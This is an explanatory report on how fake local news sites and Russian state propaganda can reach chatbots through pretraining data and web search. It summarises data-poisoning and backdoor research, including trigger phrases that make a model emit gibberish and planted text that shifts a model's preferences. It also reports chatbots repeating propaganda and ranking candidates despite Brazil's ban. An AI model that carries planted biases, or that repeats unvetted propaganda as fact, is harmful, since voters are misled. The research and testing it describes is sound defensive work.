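Chatbots in use in October 2026 may well have been trained on some pages from older sites. The Tow Center was already studying Metric Media's local sites in 2019, and Allyvia, one of the sites that Israel paid for, was publishing by February 2026. Pages from VisionHeight's network could enter the training data only of models with cutoffs after mid-September 2026. By the time voters use those models, the election will be over, though some of the candidates the pages recommend will run again.

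### From a crawl to a training set

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it supplies 97 percent of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open training set. A site may be left out of the archive even if its owner permits crawling. Mohanadasan (2026) warns in *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* that the service that delivers a site's pages to visitors may block Common Crawl's crawler without telling the owner.

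Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would get through the remaining steps. They looked at comments that an outsider posts on other people's pages, which they inserted into saved copies of real pages to avoid disturbing live sites. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

A page is injectable if it accepts comments, and a comment is captured if it remains after a program reduces the page to plain text. The last three steps in the table are the filters.

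| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page accepts comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes a test for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality test | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

The owner of a fake newspaper can put content in the main article, which text extraction is designed to keep, rather than in someone else's comment section. The pages are also in English, so the remaining filters are the simple rules and the quality test, which together let through about 14 percent of the pages in this study. If a crawler copied all 460 pages and they passed at the same rate, roughly 60 would reach the training set.

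The true number would probably be lower for pages that consist mostly of "stronger choice" sentences, because the simple rules check for repetition within a page. The Kalamazoo Beacon's 16 stories about Sean McCann look more like ordinary articles and should pass more often. The quality test would not catch their one-sidedness, because it uses a small program to score how closely a text resembles good writing, not whether it is fair. Developers often train such programs on signals like similarity to Wikipedia.

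Developers also remove duplicates. A common method splits two texts into overlapping runs of words and calculates their Jaccard similarity, which is the fraction of all distinct runs that appear in both. The sentence "Ruth Castellan is the stronger choice for voters who care about housing" contains eight runs of five words. Changing "housing" to "taxes" alters only the last run, so the two versions share seven of nine distinct runs and score 0.78. Changing "stronger" to "better" alters five runs, which leaves three shared out of 13 and a score of 0.23. If a developer treated scores above 0.75 as duplicates, the version about taxes would be discarded and the one with "better" would be kept.

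Deduplication could remove many of the American sites' pages, because they mostly changed only the issue and a few words around it. But it normally keeps one copy, so the claim would stay in the data without the repetition. In Graf and colleagues' test, removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because each comment appeared on a page with different text around it.

The developer then decides how much of each source to include, and may repeat favoured sources several times and drop much of the ordinary web. Some developers also have a language model rewrite pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims that one thing was better than another. Ordinary-sounding praise for a candidate would probably survive rewriting fairly well.

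### Experiments with planted text

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed two ways that outsiders could poison training data, or deliberately plant harmful text in it. They could buy expired domains that published datasets still pointed to, or they could edit Wikipedia. The researchers argued that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. According to *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), an attacker could poison up to 0.27 percent of a pretraining dataset through Wikipedia alone.

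That estimate depends heavily on the dataset, since it implies that Wikipedia made up about 4 percent of the text. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067 percent of documents. But the 2024 experiments also showed that an attack that made a model produce gibberish still worked after further training, even when the planted text was just 0.001 percent of the pretraining data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, then asked whether it takes more poisoned documents to compromise a larger model. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several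 hundred random tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.

The aim was a model that wrote normally until a prompt contained the trigger, and then produced gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>))

Here p is the probability that a model gives each token x<sub>t</sub> after the ones before it. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents worked just as well on the largest models, even though those trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's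 training tokens.

### Why a candidate's name is not a trigger

VisionHeight counted 460 pages, but exceeding the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment does not show that the network was big enough to poison a large model. Their trigger appeared only in the planted documents, so every example taught the model to produce gibberish after it, and no number of clean pages could teach it otherwise. Most candidates' names also appear in news reports, on official lists and on their opponents' websites, all of which affect what the model learns about them.

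A trigger also works because the attacker knows exactly what to type. Voters choose their own words, so a planted preference has to carry over to questions that the builder never wrote. The preference may also be weakened by later training if developers teach the model not to take sides in elections, whereas they can't target a secret phrase they don't know about. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish trigger would survive realistic later training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

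Graf and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to the American sites. They planted short questions and answers claiming that Citroen was better than Renault, Boeing better than Airbus or Pfizer better than Moderna, for reasons such as safety, comfort or cost. For each pair of companies, they used 40 texts in training and kept 20 for testing. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50 percent. These are the averages for their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters:

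| Planted share of training tokens | After pretraining | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Pretraining gave the models a clear preference, and instruction training removed most of it. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 percent of that preference at the highest amount of planted text, and the largest kept less than 15 percent. When the planted text had no labels marking the question and answer, the largest model kept none of it. Commercial models are far larger, and nobody knows whether the share kept continues to shrink at their size.

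Even the lowest dose was large for a fake newspaper. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001 percent is about 520,000 tokens. That is roughly 10,000 insertions of around 50 tokens each, all favouring one company, whereas VisionHeight's 460 pages were shared among all the network's candidates.

The effect of planted texts on a model's opinions may depend on their number, as it does for triggers, rather than their share of the data, at least before instruction training. The 65-million-parameter model at the middle dose and the 709-million-parameter model at the lowest dose received similar amounts of planted text, 260,000 and 284,000 tokens. Pretraining shifted their preferences by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points, although the larger model saw 11 times as much text overall. After instruction training, the shifts were 5.5 and 1.5 points.

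*Layer of Truth* (2025) tested the effect of false facts by continuing the pretraining of existing models on text that contained wrong answers. One model changed its answer to a question from "puck" to "ball". Such changes came abruptly, and at the highest dose a visible shift took only about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words. The American network would have that much text if its pages averaged 163 words. But those pages would be scattered through a vast amount of other material, while the experiment's false claims were concentrated. Some claims also took hold more easily than others at the same dose, so the result for one fact is weak evidence about another.

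### The case for a later effect

The evidence of political influence through training data is better when a government does the publishing. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese text and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia.

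Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so much of the text had spread to other sites. Such copying could help a seeded page's text enter training data, because a filter that blocks the original domain would miss the copies. VisionHeight's sites cited one another, but nobody has reported that outside sites copied their articles.

Waight and colleagues measured the effect of such text by giving an open model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, additional pretraining on Chinese news, followed by standard instruction training in English. After 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80 percent of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. State-controlled but unscripted articles on the same topics had a weaker effect.

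In this experiment, unlike in Graf and colleagues', a strong preference survived instruction training. One likely reason is that the instruction training was in English while the questions were in Chinese. Llama 2 had also been trained on relatively little Chinese, so earlier text did less to offset the new articles. An American network writing in English has neither advantage, and it would need about 14 times as many pages to match the 6,400 articles.

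Seeded pages may have more influence when they mention obscure names. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur, a language with little text online. There is similarly little text about a county commission race. If ten pages mention Ruth Castellan and one publisher seeded four of them, her name is nearly as rare as a trigger, and that publisher supplied 40 percent of the pages from which a model could learn about her. Graf and colleagues used famous companies, so their results may understate the effect on someone like her. However, a model may learn almost nothing from ten pages, whoever wrote them.

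Even if the builder deletes the sites, any copies in Common Crawl's archive will remain available to developers. But later snapshots will probably also include CyberScoop's article and other reports on the network, so a model trained in 2027 might associate the Wolverine State Report mainly with fake news.

### How to find out

Common Crawl publishes an index of the addresses it has copied, so anyone can already check whether tarheelstatereport.com appears in snapshots made after 15 September 2026. When open training sets based on those snapshots appear, researchers can search them to see which pages remained after filtering.

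Commercial training sets are secret, so testers must question the models with web search switched off. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from Chinese state media, and the models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of them correctly. The "stronger choice" sentences suit this test poorly because a model could guess the ending without having seen the sentence in training. Testers would need phrases with unusual details, and should also try them on models with earlier training cutoffs.

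A test of opinions could compare models from before and after the sites appeared:

effect = (A<sub>after</sub> − A<sub>before</sub>) − (B<sub>after</sub> − B<sub>before</sub>)

The comparison takes the share of answers that prefer a candidate the network promoted and subtracts the same share for similar candidates it ignored. This removes changes that affect all candidates, such as a new model naming a favourite more often. It can't remove the effect of genuine news about the promoted candidates, some of whom will have won.

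The cleanest experiment would be to train two copies of an open model that differ only in whether their data includes the 460 pages, and ask both the same questions. This is feasible on a small scale, since Graf and colleagues' largest training run took about nine hours on four server nodes.

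## What tests of state propaganda in chatbots have found

Researchers have tested chatbots for Russian propaganda far more often than for American fake local news, and with many more questions. The headline failure rates range from 5 to 71 percent. Most of that variation comes from differences in the questions researchers asked and in what they counted as a failure.

### The Pravda network

Many of these tests concern the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of sites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) put its 2024 output at 3.6 million articles in their NewsGuard report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. The network's operators write almost none of these articles. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the sites look independent but republish material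 from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies. The American Sunlight Project introduced the term "LLM grooming" and applied it to this network.

Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* cites Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, as saying that TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, manages the network. By 2026 the network had grown to nearly 300 sites, according to Decode39.

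Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the Pravda network's purpose was to affect chatbots' answers rather than reach human readers. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025 he told a meeting there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan had his own fake news sites, so his boast is weak evidence of what the network's operators intended.

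NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, putting each claim to each chatbot in three ways, according to the German broadcaster DW. One prompt asked neutrally whether the claim was correct, and another assumed that it was. In the third, the tester posed as a malign actor who wanted a text repeating the claim. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 151 of the 450 responses (33.55 percent), refuted them in 217 (48.22 percent) and gave no answer in 82 (18.22 percent).

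The 33 percent rate is hard to apply to voters because 150 of the 450 answers came from malign-actor prompts, and few voters ask a chatbot to write propaganda. The chatbots could have repeated a falsehood in anywhere from 1 to about 150 of the 300 answers to ordinary questions. The low figure assumes they complied with every malign-actor prompt, and the high figure assumes they complied with none.

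The result is also old, and the chatbots soon did better. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) found that in May they failed to counter the network's claims 24 percent of the time. The comparable figure for March is 52 percent, which also includes non-answers, while the 33 percent figure does not. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) adds that by May some chatbots no longer cited Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods, with links to other propaganda outlets. The same claims were available elsewhere because the network republishes what others write.

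### Grooming or data voids

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) doubted that anyone had groomed the chatbots. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, running each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 percent) cited a Pravda site, but only four of these used the link to support the false claim.

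Their 13 questions were of three kinds. Three concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five came from NewsGuard's report. The other five closely followed details in Pravda stories, such as names and places too obscure for anyone to have debunked. Each question received 32 answers, which gives these rates:

| Kind of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
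| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's claims | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Obscure details from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The overall rate R is an average of the rates r<sub>i</sub> for each kind of question, weighted by that kind's share w<sub>i</sub> of the questions:

R = Σ w<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub>

The weighted average is (3/13 × 0) + (5/13 × 8.8) + (5/13 × 12.5), or about 8 percent. With the same chatbots on the same day, the researchers could have reported 0 percent by asking only about famous falsehoods, or 12.5 percent by asking only about obscure ones.

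The choice of questions explains much of the gap between the two studies, but probably not all of it. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard questions, the rate for those questions would have been 13 percent, well below NewsGuard's 33 percent. The malign-actor prompts and the larger set of chatbots that NewsGuard tested may account for some of the rest. Nearly seven weeks had also passed since NewsGuard published its report, so the companies had had time to react and debunkings of the claims were on the web. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts and that it mixed answers repeating a claim with answers flagging it as disinformation.

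Citing Pravda was a separate problem from endorsing its claims. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Most of Copilot's citations came with some caution about the claim, but about a third of the answers that cited Pravda without supporting the claim treated it as one side of "conflicting reports".

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, chatbots would have cited Pravda on all kinds of questions. The chatbots cited it only where reliable coverage was thin, which suggests that they did so because they found little else. This is a good argument against grooming through training data, since a model that had learned Pravda's claims could repeat them on any subject. It is much weaker against grooming through web retrieval, which would produce this same pattern.

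A second argument is that a network deliberately targeting data voids would presumably choose its subjects more carefully than the Pravda network, which mass-translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media have covered it. But a network that republishes everything will also fill voids unintentionally. Sadeghi treats the two explanations as parts of the same process, in which propagandists exploit the openings that voids create.

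One of her examples is Jepp Hansen, a fictitious Danish fighter pilot. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported that he had died there while training Ukrainian forces. Almost nothing else online mentioned a pilot by that name, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, which news outlets worldwide had covered in detail, every chatbot except the Chinese model DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia.

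### Which sources chatbots cite

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a research body that NATO accredits but does not command, published the largest test in November 2026. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) studied answers about Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October. They put 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English to Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews, and collected 18,263 answers over ten weeks before and after the vote. The questions covered voting arrangements, parties, candidates, history, minority rights and security, according to *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), an account of the study by the Estonian blog Propastop.

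The researchers counted answers that cited at least one source from a hostile state. Their narrower definition of such a source covered only outlets the state owns, while the wider one also included outlets it influences.

| Language of the question | Owned or influenced | Owned |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

About half of the Russian-language figure therefore depends on a judgement about influence. The most-cited source, bb.lv, is a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. The gap between the languages is wider when only state-owned sources are counted. Russian-language answers were about 13 times as likely as Latvian ones to cite a state-owned source, and about nine times as likely to cite any source on the wider list.

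The rate for Russian-language answers also varied by chatbot. On the wider definition, it was 57.5 percent for Gemini, 41.4 percent for Claude, 20 percent for Google's AI Overviews and 16.8 percent for OpenAI's service. All four could draw on the same web, so part of the difference must come from how the companies select sources. Claude almost completely stopped citing two Russian state outlets, Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, shortly before the election, perhaps because Anthropic or a search supplier had changed a filter.

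These results don't fully support either side of the dispute over grooming. Pravda sites made up only 1 percent of the hostile citations, far fewer than openly Russian sources such as the foreign ministry and Sputnik. Hostile citations also didn't become more common as the election approached, which suggests that nobody had made a special effort to reach voters through the chatbots. But they were most common on well-documented subjects, where few would be expected if data voids were the cause. When asked whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, chatbots cited a hostile source in up to 80 percent of answers.

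A void in one language could still be part of the explanation, since Russian state sources can supply much of the Russian text on a subject that is well documented overall. But small languages don't seem to be vulnerable in general. In a companion study of the Swedish election, which covered 13,476 answers in five languages, hostile sources appeared in 20.9 percent of Russian-language answers but only 0.1 percent of Swedish ones. The rates for Arabic and Somali were below 1 percent. Sadeghi, however, had described tests in which chatbots were particularly prone to citing Pravda in Gaelic and the Nordic languages, where reliable text is scarcer online.

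The subject of a question also matters in more widely spoken languages. ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. The share was higher when the question favoured Russia.

In the Latvian test, answers to factual questions were mostly accurate, including some that cited Russian state sources. When Claude explained how Latvians elect their parliament, for instance, it drew on Russia's Central Election Commission, although Latvian official sites have the same information. Only 5.4 percent of the answers that cited the most-used hostile state media identified them as such.

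In the European Union, a chatbot that cites sanctioned outlets raises a legal question even when its answer is true. The EU blocked RT and Sputnik in 2022, but Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave users access to content from sanctioned outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

### Which claims chatbots repeat

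The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest failure rates. The study tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, and every question targeted a data void by asking about a claim that pro-Kremlin sites had promoted and mainstream media had barely covered. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of them and Mistral in 71 percent.

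"Repeated" here includes answers that mentioned a claim and warned against it. When Claude repeated a claim, it presented the claim as true in 28 percent of answers, compared with 48 percent for Mistral (about 20 and 34 percent of all 128 answers). Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 percent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20 percent, so the two models differed far more than their headline rates did.

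One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. The Global Disinformation Index says it had not, but Russia's defence ministry had announced the village's capture and Russian state media had reported it. The researchers asked Mistral eight times and got a different answer each time. In one answer it found no evidence for the claim, in another it attributed the claim to the ministry with a warning, and in others it stated the capture as fact.

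Claude sometimes searched without producing citations, so the researchers had to read its answers to see which sources it was using. A test that counts only links, like the Latvian one, could miss such cases. Blocking sites may not stop a chatbot from repeating their claims. When the researchers barred Claude from 191 sites, those sites almost vanished from its search results, but 13 of 34 answers still agreed with the false claim, compared with ten before.

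Demos's *GEO for Geopolitics*, as summarised on carlmiller.co, tested five models on material from a single influence operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. This Russian organisation is under sanctions and has links to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. Of 3,000 answers, 16.6 percent served the operation's objective, and another 30.9 percent engaged with its claims without flagging the source as sanctioned or illegitimate. The answers cited the operation's content through 437 different links across a group of sites that reinforced one another. Demos calls this "synthetic laundering" because it can make one source look like many.

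NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports a much better result from an experiment with NewsGuard. In mid-July 2026, the testers put 30 questions to each of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, for a total of 180 answers. The questions covered 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, one question was neutral and one assumed the falsehood was true. The test did not include malign-actor prompts.

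The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

Unlike the other tests, NPR's also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, and an AI answer if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. Chatbots failed less often than search results, but the AI summaries above those results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Bing's didn't debunk most of the ones they appeared for. More people see such summaries than ask chatbots for news, so the summaries' failures may affect more voters.

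Google spokesperson Davis Thompson objected that questions like these are rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The objection about rarity applies to nearly all of these tests. The Latvian study's questions come closest to what a voter might ask, because it used general questions about an election instead of building each one around a known falsehood.

### One answer under several tests

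Asked about the village of Volnoye, Claude said that, according to Russia's defence ministry, Russian forces had "liberated" it. Claude added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it couldn't find independent confirmation.

The Global Disinformation Index counted this answer in the 70 percent because it repeated the claim, but not in the smaller share that presented the claim as true. The Latvian study's method would count it as a hostile citation if it linked to one of those outlets. Alyukov and colleagues would almost certainly have classed it as not supporting disinformation, because it didn't confirm the claim.

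NPR checked whether each answer opened with an accurate yes or no (or challenged a false premise), whether it correctly assessed the premise or sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR classed answers that met all three criteria as debunkings, those that met none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled". Claude's answer included a good assessment of its sources but didn't open with a clear "no", so NPR would have classed it as muddled rather than as a debunking.

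| Test | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025 | Repeating a false claim, malign-actor prompts included | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | Confirming a false claim | 5% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, 2026 | Citing a hostile state's source, whether or not the answer was true | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |
| Global Disinformation Index, 2026 | Mentioning a false or contested claim, with or without a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
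| Global Disinformation Index, 2026 | Presenting such a claim as true | 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |
| Demos, in carlmiller.co, 2026 | Serving one operation's objective | 16.6% |
| NPR, 2026 | Anything short of a clear debunking, chatbots only | About 25% |

The two figures of about 34 percent at the top and middle of the table are not comparable, because one measures falsehoods and the other measures links, many of them in accurate answers.

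One answer from Meta AI illustrates the reason for NPR's strict standard. Asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point. The magazine had never published the claim, which came from a video imitating it. Meta AI warned that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph, where many readers would miss it.

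### The Talarico video

Some data voids last only a day or so, while a story is too new for anyone to have checked it. The false accusation against James Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate, began in one of these.

The video appeared on 20 October 2026 and showed a man who claimed to be Talarico's former student. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, until X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. The group had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, during the previous election campaign. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that similar videos misused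 real people's names and photographs against two Democratic candidates for the Senate.

Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeated the false claim when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. NewsGuard, which documented the answers, got no comment from Google or Microsoft. The links in the AI Overview didn't mention the accusation, so voters couldn't have used them to check it.

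The claim was too new to have come from training data. The tools may not have processed the video itself, because a post or page describing it would have been enough.

The question was also difficult. A man in a video had accused Talarico, so a chatbot could truthfully answer "yes" and still leave the voter with a false belief. A good answer had to add that the video was fake, or at least unverified. A chatbot could have said it was fake by 21 October, when Lead Stories reported in *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), a fact check, that the real man whose identity the video used says he isn't the person in it. NewsGuard's prompts date from the same day, so the chatbots may have searched before the fact check was online.

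Timing may also explain why Google's AI Overview failed here after doing fairly well in July. The false narratives in NPR's experiment first appeared between December and July, so most had been online for weeks or months, long enough for fact-checkers to respond. A chatbot can also recognise a thinly sourced claim without a fact check, as Claude did with Volnoye.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, doubts that Storm-1516 was necessarily aiming at chatbots and thinks it may have benefited from them incidentally. The video's large audience on X supports her view, because the operation would have reached voters even if no chatbot had repeated its claims. The fake local news sites, by contrast, had little prospect of reaching anyone without chatbots.

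### From foreign propaganda to fake local news

The closest foreign precedent for the American sites is Dougan's network, which in 2024 included fake local papers called the Boston Times and the Flagstaff Post. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 19 false narratives linked to a Russian disinformation network, putting each narrative in three forms, for a total of 570 prompts. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 32 percent of the time, often citing Dougan's sites as reliable local news, according to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024). However, a third of the prompts were written as if by a malign actor, and the stories were about matters such as a non-existent wiretap at Donald Trump's home rather than local politics.

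The finding about data voids probably applies best to partisan election sites. In the Harvard study, chatbots cited Pravda only on questions that few reliable pages could answer, and many questions about a city council race also have few reliable sources. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, also found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Free access also helps both state media and partisan sites. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, notes that state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey are free to read, unlike most reliable outlets in democracies (FDD, 2026).

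The number of pages seems to matter less. The Pravda network published millions of articles and supplied 1 percent of the hostile citations in the Latvian test, whereas ChatGPT cited a network of 37 new American sites in about half of its answers to NPR's questions in October. The comparison favors the American sites, because NPR chose races they had covered, while the Latvian questions weren't based on Pravda's articles. Even so, a few pages that address the question can evidently draw more citations than a large number of pages on other subjects.

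Sputnik and the Russian foreign ministry are also older and better known than a site launched in September 2026, and more sites link to them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Pravda's sites gained some standing because Wikipedia contributors repeatedly used them as sources. For these reasons, the rates for Russian state media are a poor guide to how often chatbots would cite an unknown American site on a well-covered subject.

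Of these findings, the chatbots' success at debunking applies least to partisan election content. Each of NPR's 15 narratives was a factual claim that NewsGuard had already checked, so a chatbot could find evidence against it and reject it. There is no such evidence against an opinion like "the stronger choice on housing", and none of the tests of state propaganda measured whether chatbots can recognise a one-sided page.

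Chatbots also can't warn users about the owner of the American sites as easily as they can about state media. When NPR's testers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT said the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. It could do so because those outlets are well known and researchers keep databases of them. The American sites were in no such database when they appeared, and nobody has identified their operator, so a chatbot could only have said that the owner was unknown.

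The high rates for Russian-language answers have little bearing on American voters who ask in English. Those who ask in Spanish may have more reason for concern, because NewsGuard found in January 2025 that chatbots did worse on news questions in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. That test covered news in general, and for an American local race there may also be almost nothing written in Spanish.

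## The Brazilian and Israeli elections

Nobody appears to have documented websites built to feed chatbots content about the Brazilian or Israeli election of October 2026. According to Emarat Al Youm's summary, Semafor placed the fake newspapers only in the United States. Portuguese-language and Hebrew-language reporting on the two campaigns describes fake accounts, AI-made videos and chatbots that gave bad answers. The websites Israel paid for were aimed at American opinion.

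This doesn't rule out such sites, because few people did work like VisionHeight's elsewhere. In Brazil, several groups collected chatbots' answers and at least one examined the sources. They would have had a fair chance of finding a large network promoting a presidential candidate, but could easily have missed a small one promoting state assembly candidates.

### Brazil's ban on recommending candidates

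Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) issued Resolution 23.755/2026, in force since March, which forbids AI tools from ranking, suggesting or prioritising candidates, giving opinions on them, or otherwise favouring any of them. The ban applies even when a user asks for a recommendation, according to an AFP story carried by Citizen Digital. The court also made platforms more liable for false content.

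Under this rule, ChatGPT's answer ranking Sean McCann first on affordability would probably have been illegal. OpenAI would have been the one breaking the rule, regardless of which pages its chatbot had read, and the ban wouldn't have applied to the person who wrote them. A one-sided answer that didn't rank the candidates would be harder to judge, because someone would have to decide whether it indirectly favoured one of them.

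The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) tested compliance in several rounds. Its study of the first round, *Boca de IA* (a play on the Portuguese term for canvassing outside a polling station), covered six chatbots and questions about candidates for president and for governor in five states. That round took place in March, before the ban took effect. In May the institute tested the same six chatbots plus DeepSeek and found that they ranked candidates more often than in March.

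The ban is unlikely to have caused the increase. DeepSeek's inclusion may account for some of it, and by May the field of candidates was probably clearer, which gave chatbots more to rank. Still, chatbots were evidently ranking candidates two months into the ban. AFP also found ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini doing so in its tests in April, and Bahia Notícias reported in *Chatbots de IA ignoram normas do TSE e tentam influenciar eleitores* that the main tools available in Brazil were still breaking the rules.

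The court's unit for countering disinformation gave a more favorable assessment. On 2 September it told the Electoral Prosecution Office that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when asked to recommend candidates. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) compares that assessment with a study of eight chatbots and suggests that the court was generous. Both the court and the study could have accurately described what they saw, because chatbots tend to refuse direct requests for a recommendation but, according to The Brazilian Report, can give one in response to the right prompt. A tester who asks only the direct question will therefore see mostly refusals.

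In August, Nascimento argued in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* (2026) that Brazil had a rule for chatbots but no public tests of whether they obeyed it. The disagreement in September supports this, because without an agreed set of prompts, the court and its critics could each cite real chatbot answers as evidence.

A later result shows how hard the word "prioritise" is to apply. The Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institute, found that chatbots avoided recommending anyone but named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7 percent of the answers that mentioned both. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, reports that this order is not a sign of political preference. A likely reason is that far more text mentions Lula, who is the president and has been running for the office since 1989. Alphabetical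 order would put Flávio Bolsonaro first by either name. A chatbot has to name somebody first, but it could choose the order at random.

### The Ekō study

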